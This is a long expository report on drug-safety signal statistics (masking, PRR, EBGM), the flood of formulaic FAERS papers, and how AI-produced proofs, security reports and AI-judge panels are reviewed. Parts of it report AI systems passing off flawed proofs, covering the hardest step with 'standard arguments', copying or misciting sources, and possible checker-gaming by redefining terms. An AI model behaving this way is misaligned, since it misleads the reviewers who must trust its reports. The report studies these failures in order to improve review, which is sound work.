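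In a simulation of about two million tables, Maignen and colleagues found that removing masking products increased PRR flags by 8.5%. They report a similar increase in real databases. No one has properly measured how many of these extra flags are real. The team suggests that experts assess flags without knowing which ones appeared only after removal, since that knowledge could influence their judgement.

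An analyst who removes heavily reported products to reveal hidden signals could keep removing them until the expected result appears. This is like trying seven analyses and publishing the most striking one. An agency could limit this risk by deciding in advance which products to remove, but there is no agreed masking ratio at which removal becomes worthwhile. PROTECT, the European research project, advises agencies to consider unmasking if masking is a concern, but doesn't specify exactly when.

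Reports that name both products cause a different problem. Suppose five of A's eight reports of the event also name M. Removing all of M's reports leaves A with three and a PRR of 3.6 instead of 9.9. The lower figure is fairer to A if M caused those five cases, but if A caused them, the removal discards most of the evidence. Maignen and colleagues found that the amount of masking analysts measure depends strongly on how they allocate such reports.

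Finding out what to remove can take a lot of computing, because an exact check of the PRR needs a separate calculation for every combination of product, possible masking product and event. An event reported with 2,000 products needs about four million calculations. For common events, the simple formula gives a good approximation with far fewer calculations. It is less reliable for the lower limit when an event has fewer than 100 reports, and masking is most common among those events.

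An agency could start by listing the events for which one product supplies more than half of the reports. This takes only one check per event and would find the worst cases of masking by a single product. It would miss cases where two products together mask a third, and slight masking of the kind that affected fusafungine.

### How smaller comparison groups can help or hurt

Analyzing reports within subgroups can reduce masking by keeping the masking product's reports out of the comparison. If M is a vaccine for infants and A is a drug for adults, comparing A's reports only with other reports about adults excludes M's reports without anyone having to identify M.

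Vaccines account for so many of the reports about children that the choice of comparison reports matters a great deal. Dodd, Păcurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, calculated the ROR for children's medicines in EudraVigilance with and without vaccine reports. Removing vaccine reports generally lowered the ROR, both for real side effects and for unrelated drug-event pairs, but raised it for real side effects that are also common after vaccination.

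The masking ratio explains both results. Suppose vaccines account for 60% of all reports for infants but only 10% of the liver failure reports. Removing vaccines would multiply the observed-to-expected ratio for liver failure with other medicines by (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.44, so a real side effect might no longer be flagged. Dodd and colleagues therefore recommend dividing reports by age, and removing vaccines only when studying events that people typically report after vaccination at that age.

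Small comparison groups can also make masking much worse. To reduce confounding, analysts sometimes compare a drug only with other drugs for the same disease. If M were the only other drug for A's disease, A's PRR would be 0.20% / 3.60%, or 0.06, and A would seem to protect people from the event.

In *Masking in Active Comparator Designs in Pharmacovigilance*, Bai, Douros and Gravel (2024) studied a real example in FAERS involving two related diabetes drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. In 2007, concerns about rosiglitazone's effects on the heart led to a surge of reports. The researchers calculated pioglitazone's PRR with and without rosiglitazone's reports, first against all drugs and then only against other diabetes treatments.

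| Increase in pioglitazone's PRR without rosiglitazone | Compared with all drugs | Compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, before the concerns | 0% | 10% |
| Heart attack, after the concerns | 41% | 1,800% |
| Heart failure, before the concerns | 1% | 62% |
| Heart failure, after the concerns | 4% | 103% |

A 1,800% increase means the PRR became 19 times as large. This shows that a comparison chosen to remove one bias can introduce another, especially when publicity has affected reports about a competing drug. It does not show that pioglitazone causes heart attacks, since 19 times a very low PRR may still be unremarkable.

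A dominant product can even hide its own side effects. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) compares drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, and methylphenidate accounts for 51.3% of the reports. Methylphenidate's observed-to-expected ratio for an event therefore cannot exceed 1/0.513, or 1.95, even if every report of that event names the drug. To address this, the study repeated the analysis with children's reports for all drugs. Methylphenidate still had no strong signals, so its dominance within the group probably does not explain their absence.

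Some researchers let a computer form the groups. *A stratification method based on clustering* (2020) does this with 1,081,898 Chinese records. It counts a known side effect as masked whenever a statistic does not flag it. This exaggerates masking, because many known side effects have too few reports to produce a flag with any comparison group.

### Regression as an alternative to removal

Regression can correct for masking without discarding reports. It estimates product M's association with the event separately, so M's 1,800 reports no longer inflate the background rate used for product A. If reports name both products, the model uses those that name only one to estimate how much of the association to attribute to each.

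Software can select the products that are disproportionately reported with an event and include them all in the model, so analysts don't have to know in advance which product is responsible. A team that included employees of Oracle, which makes such software, tested this on VAERS reports up to October 2021, comparing regression with the EBGM for seven events after COVID-19 vaccination. The regression estimates were higher for all seven, by an average of about 40% for Bell's palsy (facial weakness) and 230% for shingles.

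For three of the events, the team checked the result by removing the products that the regression had identified. For shingles, these were chickenpox vaccines, which can cause shingles in rare cases. Removing them raised the PRR for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from 0.76 to 2.3. This confirms that chickenpox vaccines had masked the association, but does not show that the COVID-19 vaccine causes shingles.

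The researchers chose the seven events because they showed strong masking, so most other pairs would change much less. By the team's criteria, masking potentially affected 2.3% of the associations for COVID-19 vaccines and 0.3% of those for other vaccines. The test also had no reference set, so it couldn't show whether regression found more real side effects overall or just produced more flags.

Regression takes more computing than a two-by-two table, and its results are harder for a reviewer to check by hand. In the VAERS test, its estimates also fluctuated more than the EBGM as new reports arrived, so a pair could move on and off a worklist from month to month.

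## How AI-assisted findings are reviewed in drug safety, mathematics and software

Anyone can download the FDA's files of suspected side effects and calculate the same statistics as a regulatory agency. So many researchers now do this that journals struggle to review the resulting papers. Mathematicians face a similar shortage of reviewers for AI-written proofs, as do software maintainers for AI-written reports of security flaws.

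### Mass-produced papers on drug safety

The number of published studies that searched FAERS for signals rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of the 2024 studies, nearly 60% of its papers that year.

Many of these papers follow a template. The researchers choose a drug, calculate four statistics for every event reported with it, and list the events that pass. They often add a flow chart of how they selected the reports and a plot of how soon the events began. Charles Khouri, whose team tested seven versions of the ROR analysis in VigiBase, told Retraction Watch that such papers have no research question. He cited a paper that linked sildenafil with pulmonary hypertension, which doctors prescribe the drug to treat.

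Zhong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications*, screened reports about fenfluramine, a treatment for two severe forms of epilepsy. The reports concerned 2,612 patients, and 145 events passed all four tests. The researchers named 11 that were missing from the drug's label, including pneumonia, crying and urinary retention. Eight of the 11 still passed when the researchers used only reports from health professionals.

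That check reduces the influence of reports from patients and families, but it doesn't account for the disease being treated. The paper also counts seizures among fenfluramine's typical side effects. The label does list them, but people take the drug because they have seizures, so this drug-seizure pair would probably pass all four tests even if the drug never caused a seizure. Agency reviewers could look for evidence of the cause in the written case accounts, which the public files leave out.

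### An EBGM without shrinkage

Zhong and colleagues used four statistics to reduce false positives. All four come from the same two-by-two table, which limits what their agreement can show. In this paper, two of them are also the same number on different scales. The formula for the EBGM is

EBGM = *a* × *N* / [(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*)]

This is the observed count divided by the expected count, with no prior and no shrinkage. The paper's IC values are the base-2 logarithms of its EBGM values. For nervous system disorders, the EBGM is 3.53 and the IC is log₂ 3.53, or 1.82.

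The paper calculates the lower limit, the EBGM05, in much the same way as the lower limit of an ROR:

EBGM05 = exp[ln EBGM − 1.64 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

The earlier pair had three reports against 0.5 expected. If the event has 2,000 reports in a database of a million, this formula gives a lower limit of 2.3, which is above the usual cut-off of 2. The real EB05, calculated with the invented prior from the earlier example, is about 0.8.

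The error hardly matters for nervous system disorders as a group, because shrinkage would barely change an estimate based on 2,497 reports. It matters more for single events with only a few reports. Some of those may still have failed the IC test, since the paper's formula for the IC's lower limit does include a prior.

One paper cannot show how common the error is, and some papers in this style avoid it. For example, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculated the EBGM in *Adverse event profile of fondaparinux sodium* with openEBGM, a software package that estimates the prior from the data.

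Papers also differ in how they combine the four results. Jin and colleagues counted a pair as a signal if any one statistic flagged it, which in practice meant applying the loosest rule. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026) called a pair a confirmed signal only if all four flagged it, in their study of heart and kidney drugs, *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*. The two methods could produce very different lists from the same reports.

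Lin and colleagues then scored each signal from 0 to 8, with two points for passing all four tests. But only pairs that had passed all four were scored, so every score included those two points and they did not affect the ranking.

### How strong is the evidence that AI is involved?

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for signs of mass production in papers based on 36 health datasets. They fitted a forecasting model to the number of papers published each year from 2014 to 2022, then compared its forecasts with the numbers for 2023 to 2025. Nine datasets, including FAERS, had more papers in 2025 than the upper limit of the forecast's 95% range and also showed other signs of mass production. Researchers published 23,005 papers based on these nine datasets that year, about 11,600 more than forecast.

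Papers on FAERS increased 5.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.4-fold for genomics papers, the control group. The titles of FAERS papers also became more alike. The share containing "analysis" rose from 32% to 50%, and the share containing "safety" rose from 7% to 20%. In genomics, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The number of FAERS papers with an author affiliation in China rose from 102 to 843, about two-thirds of the 2025 total.

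These figures make mass production likely, but they are only circumstantial evidence of AI use. Spick and colleagues studied publication records and did not review individual papers. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, from individuals who each use a language model.

The timing is also inconclusive. The number of papers on some other datasets began to exceed forecasts in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, but the number on FAERS did so only in 2024. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered the datasets at different times. Researchers could also have copied a successful template without AI, since the free software OpenVigil already makes FAERS easier to analyse.

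The suspicion of AI use began with another dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* described how conveniently formatted data could let AI support the whole process of producing a paper. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, cite its count of four formulaic NHANES papers a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 by early October.

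Richardson and Spick (2025) argue in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science* that open data, faster computers and generative AI have together removed many of the steps that used to slow researchers down. If so, journals have to deal with the extra papers whether or not anyone can prove how the authors wrote them.

### What journals have done

In July 2025 *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped considering disproportionality studies of spontaneous reports unless its editors had invited them. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, told Retraction Watch that methodological problems in such papers had led to a rejection rate of over 80%, and that the number of submissions was unmanageable even with extra staff.

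Since May 2025, the publisher Frontiers has required independent validation of any study based on a health dataset, rather than banning such studies. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and published nine since it updated its guidelines in 2025. The two counts cover different periods, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

The filter does not catch every study that relies on a single source of side-effect reports. Lin and colleagues published a study in another Frontiers journal in June 2026 that took its reports only from FAERS, and they left validation in other databases to future work. The journal may have accepted their computer analysis of the drugs' molecular targets as validation, although that analysis does not test whether patients suffered the side effects.

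Retraction has done little to remove weak papers. By September 2025, journals had retracted only two papers based on FAERS, one because it named a co-author who had not consented and the other during a clean-up of suspected paper-mill articles. Khouri points out that most of the papers are useless but not fraudulent, so editors have no clear grounds for retracting them.

A complete ban would also block useful work. Khouri estimates that 60% to 70% of label changes after a drug goes on sale come from databases like FAERS. He cites an analysis that suggested a link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer. Later studies supported the link, and it led to a label change. But patients may stop taking a drug they need after reading about a supposed signal, and researchers may spend money investigating it.

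Spick and colleagues propose more radical changes. Data owners could approve each use of a dataset and require researchers to register their analysis in advance. Scientists could also treat any simple association in an open dataset as "effectively already available online", and so not worth a paper. This would suit FAERS quite well, because anyone can calculate the ROR for a particular pair in minutes. A paper would then need to add something more, such as a review of the cases or a better comparison group.

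### The READUS-PV guideline

Thirty-four experts from universities, companies and regulators wrote READUS-PV, a guideline for these studies. It includes a checklist of what authors should report so that readers can see what the researchers planned, did and found.

Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 disproportionality studies, of which 78% did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison group, and 32% did not specify a threshold for a signal. Without a stated threshold, nobody can repeat the analysis or tell whether the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results.

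Some researchers now follow the READUS-PV guideline closely. *Disproportionate reporting of euglycaemic and diabetic ketoacidosis with SGLT-2 inhibitors*, a 2026 study of diabetes drugs, starts from a specific question about a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Its researchers fixed their plan before extracting any data, ran the analysis in both FAERS and Japan's database, and published a completed checklist. Others seem unaware of the guideline, including Lin and colleagues, who wrote about two years after it appeared that no single guideline formally covers studies of this kind.

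A study can meet the guideline and still produce many false flags. Jin and colleagues say they followed the checklist strictly. They clearly describe their rule of accepting a flag from any one statistic, so readers can at least see how loose it is. The guideline's developers warn against using it to judge whether a study is good or a signal is real.

Hammad and colleagues call READUS-PV a commendable first step, but note that nobody has yet tested whether it reduces false positives. They want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which early findings researchers should publish. *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025), by Khouri and others, goes beyond a reporting checklist and proposes criteria for recognising high-quality studies and robust signals.

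### AI-generated answers to 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, some famous and others that hardly anyone has tried. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. "Open" may only mean that someone looked for a published solution and didn't find one.

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, an AI agent built on the company's Gemini model, all 700 problems then listed as open. According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), they could not have checked 700 answers by hand, so Aletheia included a verifier that checked its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and passed on those that might be correct.

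| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 5 |

Mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant topics, first removed wrong answers quickly, accepting some mistakes. Specialists then examined the remaining 27 candidates in detail and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

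More than two-thirds of the 200 answers were fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had passed them. Another 50 were valid proofs, but of something other than the intended problem. In some cases, a technical term had more than one accepted meaning, and the researchers had not given Aletheia the definition used on Bloom's website. In others, a condition was missing from the website or from Erdős's paper, which made the problem far too easy.

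Checking whether a solution was new took the most work. Eight of the 13 meaningful answers already existed in the literature. Aletheia had found five of them there and had apparently worked out the other three independently. The solution to one problem was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were answering a question Erdős had posed. Another, problem 397, was a variant of a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

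Further literature searches reduced the researchers' count of new answers from nine to five, of which two solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. Five is an upper limit, because earlier solutions may still turn up. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They searched Aletheia's records for signs of direct copying, but this could not rule out that it had reproduced an argument learned in training.

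The team's experts judged that none of the five answers would make a research paper by itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the early AI solutions to Erdős problems as low-hanging fruit.

Most of the 13 problems already had solutions, so 13 out of 700 is not the agent's success rate at proving open problems. People graded only the answers that the verifier had passed, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 488 were correct.

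AI systems have since solved much harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, as a turning point for AI in research mathematics. The December 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to what current models can prove, but they still show how much of the reviewers' work begins after they know a proof is correct.

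### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used one for this work. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to check it for gaps, however long it is.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that translates ordinary proofs into Lean. Its developers tested it on two papers that mathematicians had written with AI help, one of which grew out of Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051. The system formalised all seven target theorems, using about 300 smaller results, and left no step unproved.

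A dishonest or careless submission might still get past the checker by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, assuming the conclusion, or proving a slightly different theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator. It requires the submitted statement and all the definitions it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch in isolation.

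Someone still has to decide whether the trusted copy expresses the question mathematicians care about. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of those problems. One of the others concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

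Passing a proof checker also does not show that a proof is new or interesting. Feng and colleagues point out that a checker would not have helped with any of their main difficulties, which were misread problems, solutions that already existed and missing credit. Relying on a checker can also mean rejecting sound mathematics that nobody has managed to translate into its formal language. Only a small part of the research literature exists in Lean, so an AI system may have to rebuild standard results before it can use them.

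Adamczewski and Bloom considered the importance of the problems and the meaning of their formal statements before any AI model attempted them. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found them, and he checked the formal statements that an AI system had written for 17 of them. The test has 68 conjectures. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other models solved none.

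This arrangement saves a lot of expert time because Lean can grade any number of new models on the same statements. Experts would still need to study a successful proof to see whether it contains a new idea, but they would read only a few proofs, all already known to be correct.

It also includes a count of failures, which announcements of AI successes usually lack. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists open problems that AI-assisted papers report as resolved, but cautions against treating the list as a definitive count. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) likewise treats the community's online list of AI work on Erdős problems as a record of varied activity. Neither list can show how often AI succeeds, because nobody recorded all the unsuccessful attempts.

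### What human referees add

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and journals rely on experts to read them. The First Proof project tested AI under similar conditions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Four AI systems, each given up to 24 hours, produced 39 solutions.

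Thirty specialists reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had at least two referees, so the specialists wrote at least 78 reports, most of them during a two-day meeting at Harvard. They gave the most weight to correctness but also considered novelty, clarity and proper citation.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining one, a geometry problem. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

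The referees' comments show why these proofs take so long to check. The AI systems often wrote out the routine parts in great detail but covered the hardest step briefly, writing that it followed from "standard arguments". A reader who sampled a few pages might see only careful work and miss the gap. Some solutions also cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, sometimes line by line, and reused the paper's terms and labels without citing it. Lean could have confirmed that the mathematics was correct, but only a reader who knew the earlier paper would have noticed the copying. Referees also recognised originality, and were impressed when one system solved a problem about random processes by a different method from the human solution.

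Human review is expensive to repeat, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that every new AI system would need another round of grading. They also note that the verdicts are partly subjective. Some First Proof referees had to ask the organisers where the boundaries between the four grades lay.

### Security reports and vulnerability databases

In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. When maintainers receive a report of one, they check whether the flaw exists, whether an outsider could reach it, and how much damage it could cause. They can confirm that the flaw exists in minutes if the report includes a short test that reliably makes the program fail, but without such a test they can spend hours disproving a long, plausible description.

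In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, said that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all its reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, so the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The rewards had given people a reason to send in many weak ones.

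The 5% figure includes reports that people wrote without AI, so it does not measure the accuracy of AI tools. It also predates the models of 2026. Some AI-assisted reports were already good in 2025, when curl's developers fixed dozens of bugs from a list that one researcher had compiled with AI tools.

Some laboratories do the first review themselves. In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities found by its AI agent Big Sleep, and said that a human expert had checked the reports before maintainers received them. This moves part of the work from volunteers to the company that produced the findings. As with lists of solved mathematical problems, calculating the share of candidates that survive review requires the number rejected as well as the 20 successes.

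After maintainers confirm a vulnerability, it usually gets an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US National Vulnerability Database adds details to these entries, such as a severity score from 0 to 10. Its staff fell far behind in 2024. In April 2025 they deferred work on entries from before 2018, but still gave priority to any listed in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

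Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability within the next 30 days. A flaw can have a high severity score but a low probability of attack, for example if few people run the affected program. These tools help people decide which known vulnerabilities to fix first, but they give maintainers little help in finding out whether a new report is true.

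### Which survival rates can be compared

The two projects on Erdős problems are the closest match, because both recorded every attempt and drew on the same collection. Aletheia produced apparently new answers to five of 700 problems (0.7%), and the agent that worked in Lean resolved nine of 353 statements (2.5%). Even these rates are not directly comparable, because the 353 statements include separate parts and variants of the same problem, so one problem could count as several successes.

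First Proof's result of seven out of ten problems solved is not comparable with these figures. Its problems all had known solutions of at most eight pages, while an open Erdős problem may be far harder. A problem also counted as solved if any of four systems solved it.

The survival rates for Aletheia, curl and EMA are not directly comparable because they start from different stages of filtering. Curl's 5% covers everything people sent in. Aletheia's 6.5% is the share of graded answers that were meaningful, after an AI verifier had already removed most of its answers. EMA's 2.7% starts later still, with drug-event pairs that staff had already picked out for review. If EMA counted from every pair its system highlights, its rate would be far lower, although its reviews would be just as good.

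## Which parts of the drug-safety model carry over to AI-produced findings

In 2021 Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues compared this monitoring with drug safety part by part in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024). They want patients, clinicians and developers to be able to report an "adverse AI-system reaction", and hospitals to describe their AI systems in a shared vocabulary, similar to the one MedDRA provides for medical events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards using data to judge AI regulation, and includes FAERS among its medical examples.

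These proposals concern harm that AI systems cause. Even for such harm, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has validated a method for monitoring AI after release. No one seems to have tried disproportionality statistics on the theorems, bug reports and hypotheses that AI systems produce. Any judgement about whether the drug-safety model would work for these findings therefore relies on evidence from related problems and inference from how the statistics behave.

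### The nearest thing to a test

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on real reports. The method looks for groups of people who are over-represented in reports about a single system, such as a vaccine or a lender's decisions. If a group makes up a share μ₀ of everyone the system affects and a share μ of the reports, the method tests whether μ is greater than β × μ₀, where the analyst chooses β.

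A group may be over-represented only because its members report harm more readily. If the group is over-represented by a factor of β, and its number of reports per actual harm is at most *b* times the average, then its relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

The test can run after every report and still limit the overall chance of a false flag, which routine drug screening doesn't guarantee. One version works like a bet that a group is over-represented. The stake grows when a report comes from the group and shrinks when it doesn't. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false flag, the method flags a group once its stake reaches 290 times its starting value.

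Dai and colleagues ran versions of the test on American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. These versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 between late February and 20 April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports. But the researchers already knew which event to look for and could estimate who had been vaccinated. They also assumed that reports arrive independently.

An AI laboratory could apply the same test to its own system. For example, it could check whether geometry makes up 10% of the problems the system attempts but more than 20% of its failures. This use is an inference from the method, and nobody seems to have tried it.

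### Repeated failures and single findings

Disproportionality needs many coded reports of the same pair, which a log of AI failures can supply. The earlier 12-report example carries over with an AI system in place of the drug and invented citations in place of liver failure. Of a million logged failures, 600 come from this system, 2,000 are invented citations, and 12 are both. The expected count is still 1.2 and the IC 2.9. A reviewer who sees the flag knows to check this system's citations first, though the flag does not identify which of the system's later findings are wrong.

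The IC can't, however, rank this system's proofs of theorems that each appear only once in the log. For each of them, the expected count is 600 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0006, and the IC is log₂(1.5/0.5006), or about 1.6, whether the proof is right or wrong.

Public records of AI failures are also much sparser than FAERS. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries represented two harmful conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 total presumably comes from three composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

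According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it is still unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that news reports lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. The EU now requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them into one database.

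Medical devices that use AI already have a coded reporting system. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 FDA reports on such devices. About 91% were coded "malfunction", which doesn't show what the AI got wrong, and none recorded where the event happened. Two were coded as deaths, but neither family attributed the death to the device. Even a good statistic based on counts of these codes would therefore reveal little about the AI.

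### A denominator that drug agencies lack

Unlike a drug agency, a laboratory that logs every attempt has the denominator it needs to calculate a failure rate directly, so it doesn't have to rely on disproportionality.

The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose the system with 12 invented citations made 3,000 attempts and failed in 600 of them, while all other systems made 2 million attempts and failed in 999,400. The PRR for invented citations is about 10. But the system invented a citation in 0.4% of its attempts, compared with 0.1% for the others, so it is only four times as likely to invent one. The PRR exaggerates the difference because this system fails less often at everything else.

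People who receive findings from outside usually lack this information. The maintainers of curl, for example, see the reports people send but not the attempts they discarded. Disproportionality may still be useful to them, with the same caveats as in drug safety.

### When 12 reports are really one

Twelve doctors who report liver failure have usually seen 12 patients. Twelve copies of one AI model may make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a faulty search tool. If reviewers merge the 12 invented citations into one report, the IC becomes

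log₂[(1 + 0.5) / (1.2 + 0.5)] ≈ −0.2

A pair that stood far above the expected count is now slightly below it.

The betting test has the same weakness. If geometry makes up 10% of attempts and β is 2, each geometry failure can multiply the stake by up to 1.8. Ten copies of one failure could then push the stake past the 290-fold limit.

Software can help with the simplest duplicates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a program that compares a new report's text with older incidents and ranks the closest matches for a curator. This finds two descriptions of the same event, but it may miss a shared cause behind two failures that look different.

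Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A reviewer who merged duplicates by company name would have counted these models as independent sources.

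The same problem affects AI judges, which laboratories use to check other models' work. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to several panels:

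| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 | Kohli |

The three leading models in the second row were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. In Kohli's test, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they all agreed. Those items came from language tests on which people often disagree too, so unanimous judges may do better on clearer questions.

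More sophisticated ways of combining AI judges' votes help little. Methods that weighted Kohli's judges by accuracy or estimated their error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual result and the result expected from independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

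When Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

A proof checker, or a test that makes a program crash, avoids much of this problem because it checks the finding itself. If ten models wrongly report the same bug that crashes a program, the test still won't make the program crash.

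### Errors that every system makes

Disproportionality compares each system with the rest of the stream, so it misses errors that all systems make equally often. For example, a quarter of Aletheia's graded answers were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem. If every system made this error at the same rate, the ratio of observed to expected errors would be 1 for each, and the method would flag none of them, even if the rate rose to half.

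Some errors are common to all the models in a test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. A few of these may be mistakes in the answer key. Those models are old, but Kohli found more recently that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one.

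To fix this, reviewers need a standard that doesn't come from the AI-produced findings themselves. They could set a fixed limit, such as misread problems in no more than 5% of answers, or measure how often human experts make the same mistake. Regulators do something similar when they compare reports of an illness with its rate in health records.

A system that supplies most of the reports can also hide signals, both its own and those of other systems. Two products, an instrument that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, supplied 594 of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports. If one AI system supplied 80% of all logged failures and 95% of the invented citations, including it in the calculation would cut every other system's observed-to-expected ratio for invented citations by three quarters. The dominant system's own ratio could not exceed 1.25, even if it supplied every invented citation.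 Failure rates per attempt avoid this masking because each system's rate is calculated separately.

### Ranking single findings

A score like vigiRank suits single findings better than disproportionality does. It uses past verdicts to estimate which features good candidates share, so a finding doesn't have to recur. For a bug report, those features might include whether a test reproduces the flaw, whether the faulty code runs by default, and how many of the AI system's earlier reports turned out to be real.

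Caster and colleagues say that refitting vigiRank is the most ambitious way to adapt it to another database and the most likely to succeed. A version for AI findings would need new features as well as new weights, so fitting it would require many expert verdicts. vigiRank was developed using 264 past signals. Aletheia's rate of meaningful answers was 6.5%, and at that rate mathematicians would have to grade about 4,000 answers to find 264 meaningful ones.

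By then the AI system might have changed. A drug's chemistry stays the same for decades, so signals from 2003 to 2007 could still help rank pairs in 2014. A new version of an AI model may stop making the errors that the score was fitted to penalise and start making others.

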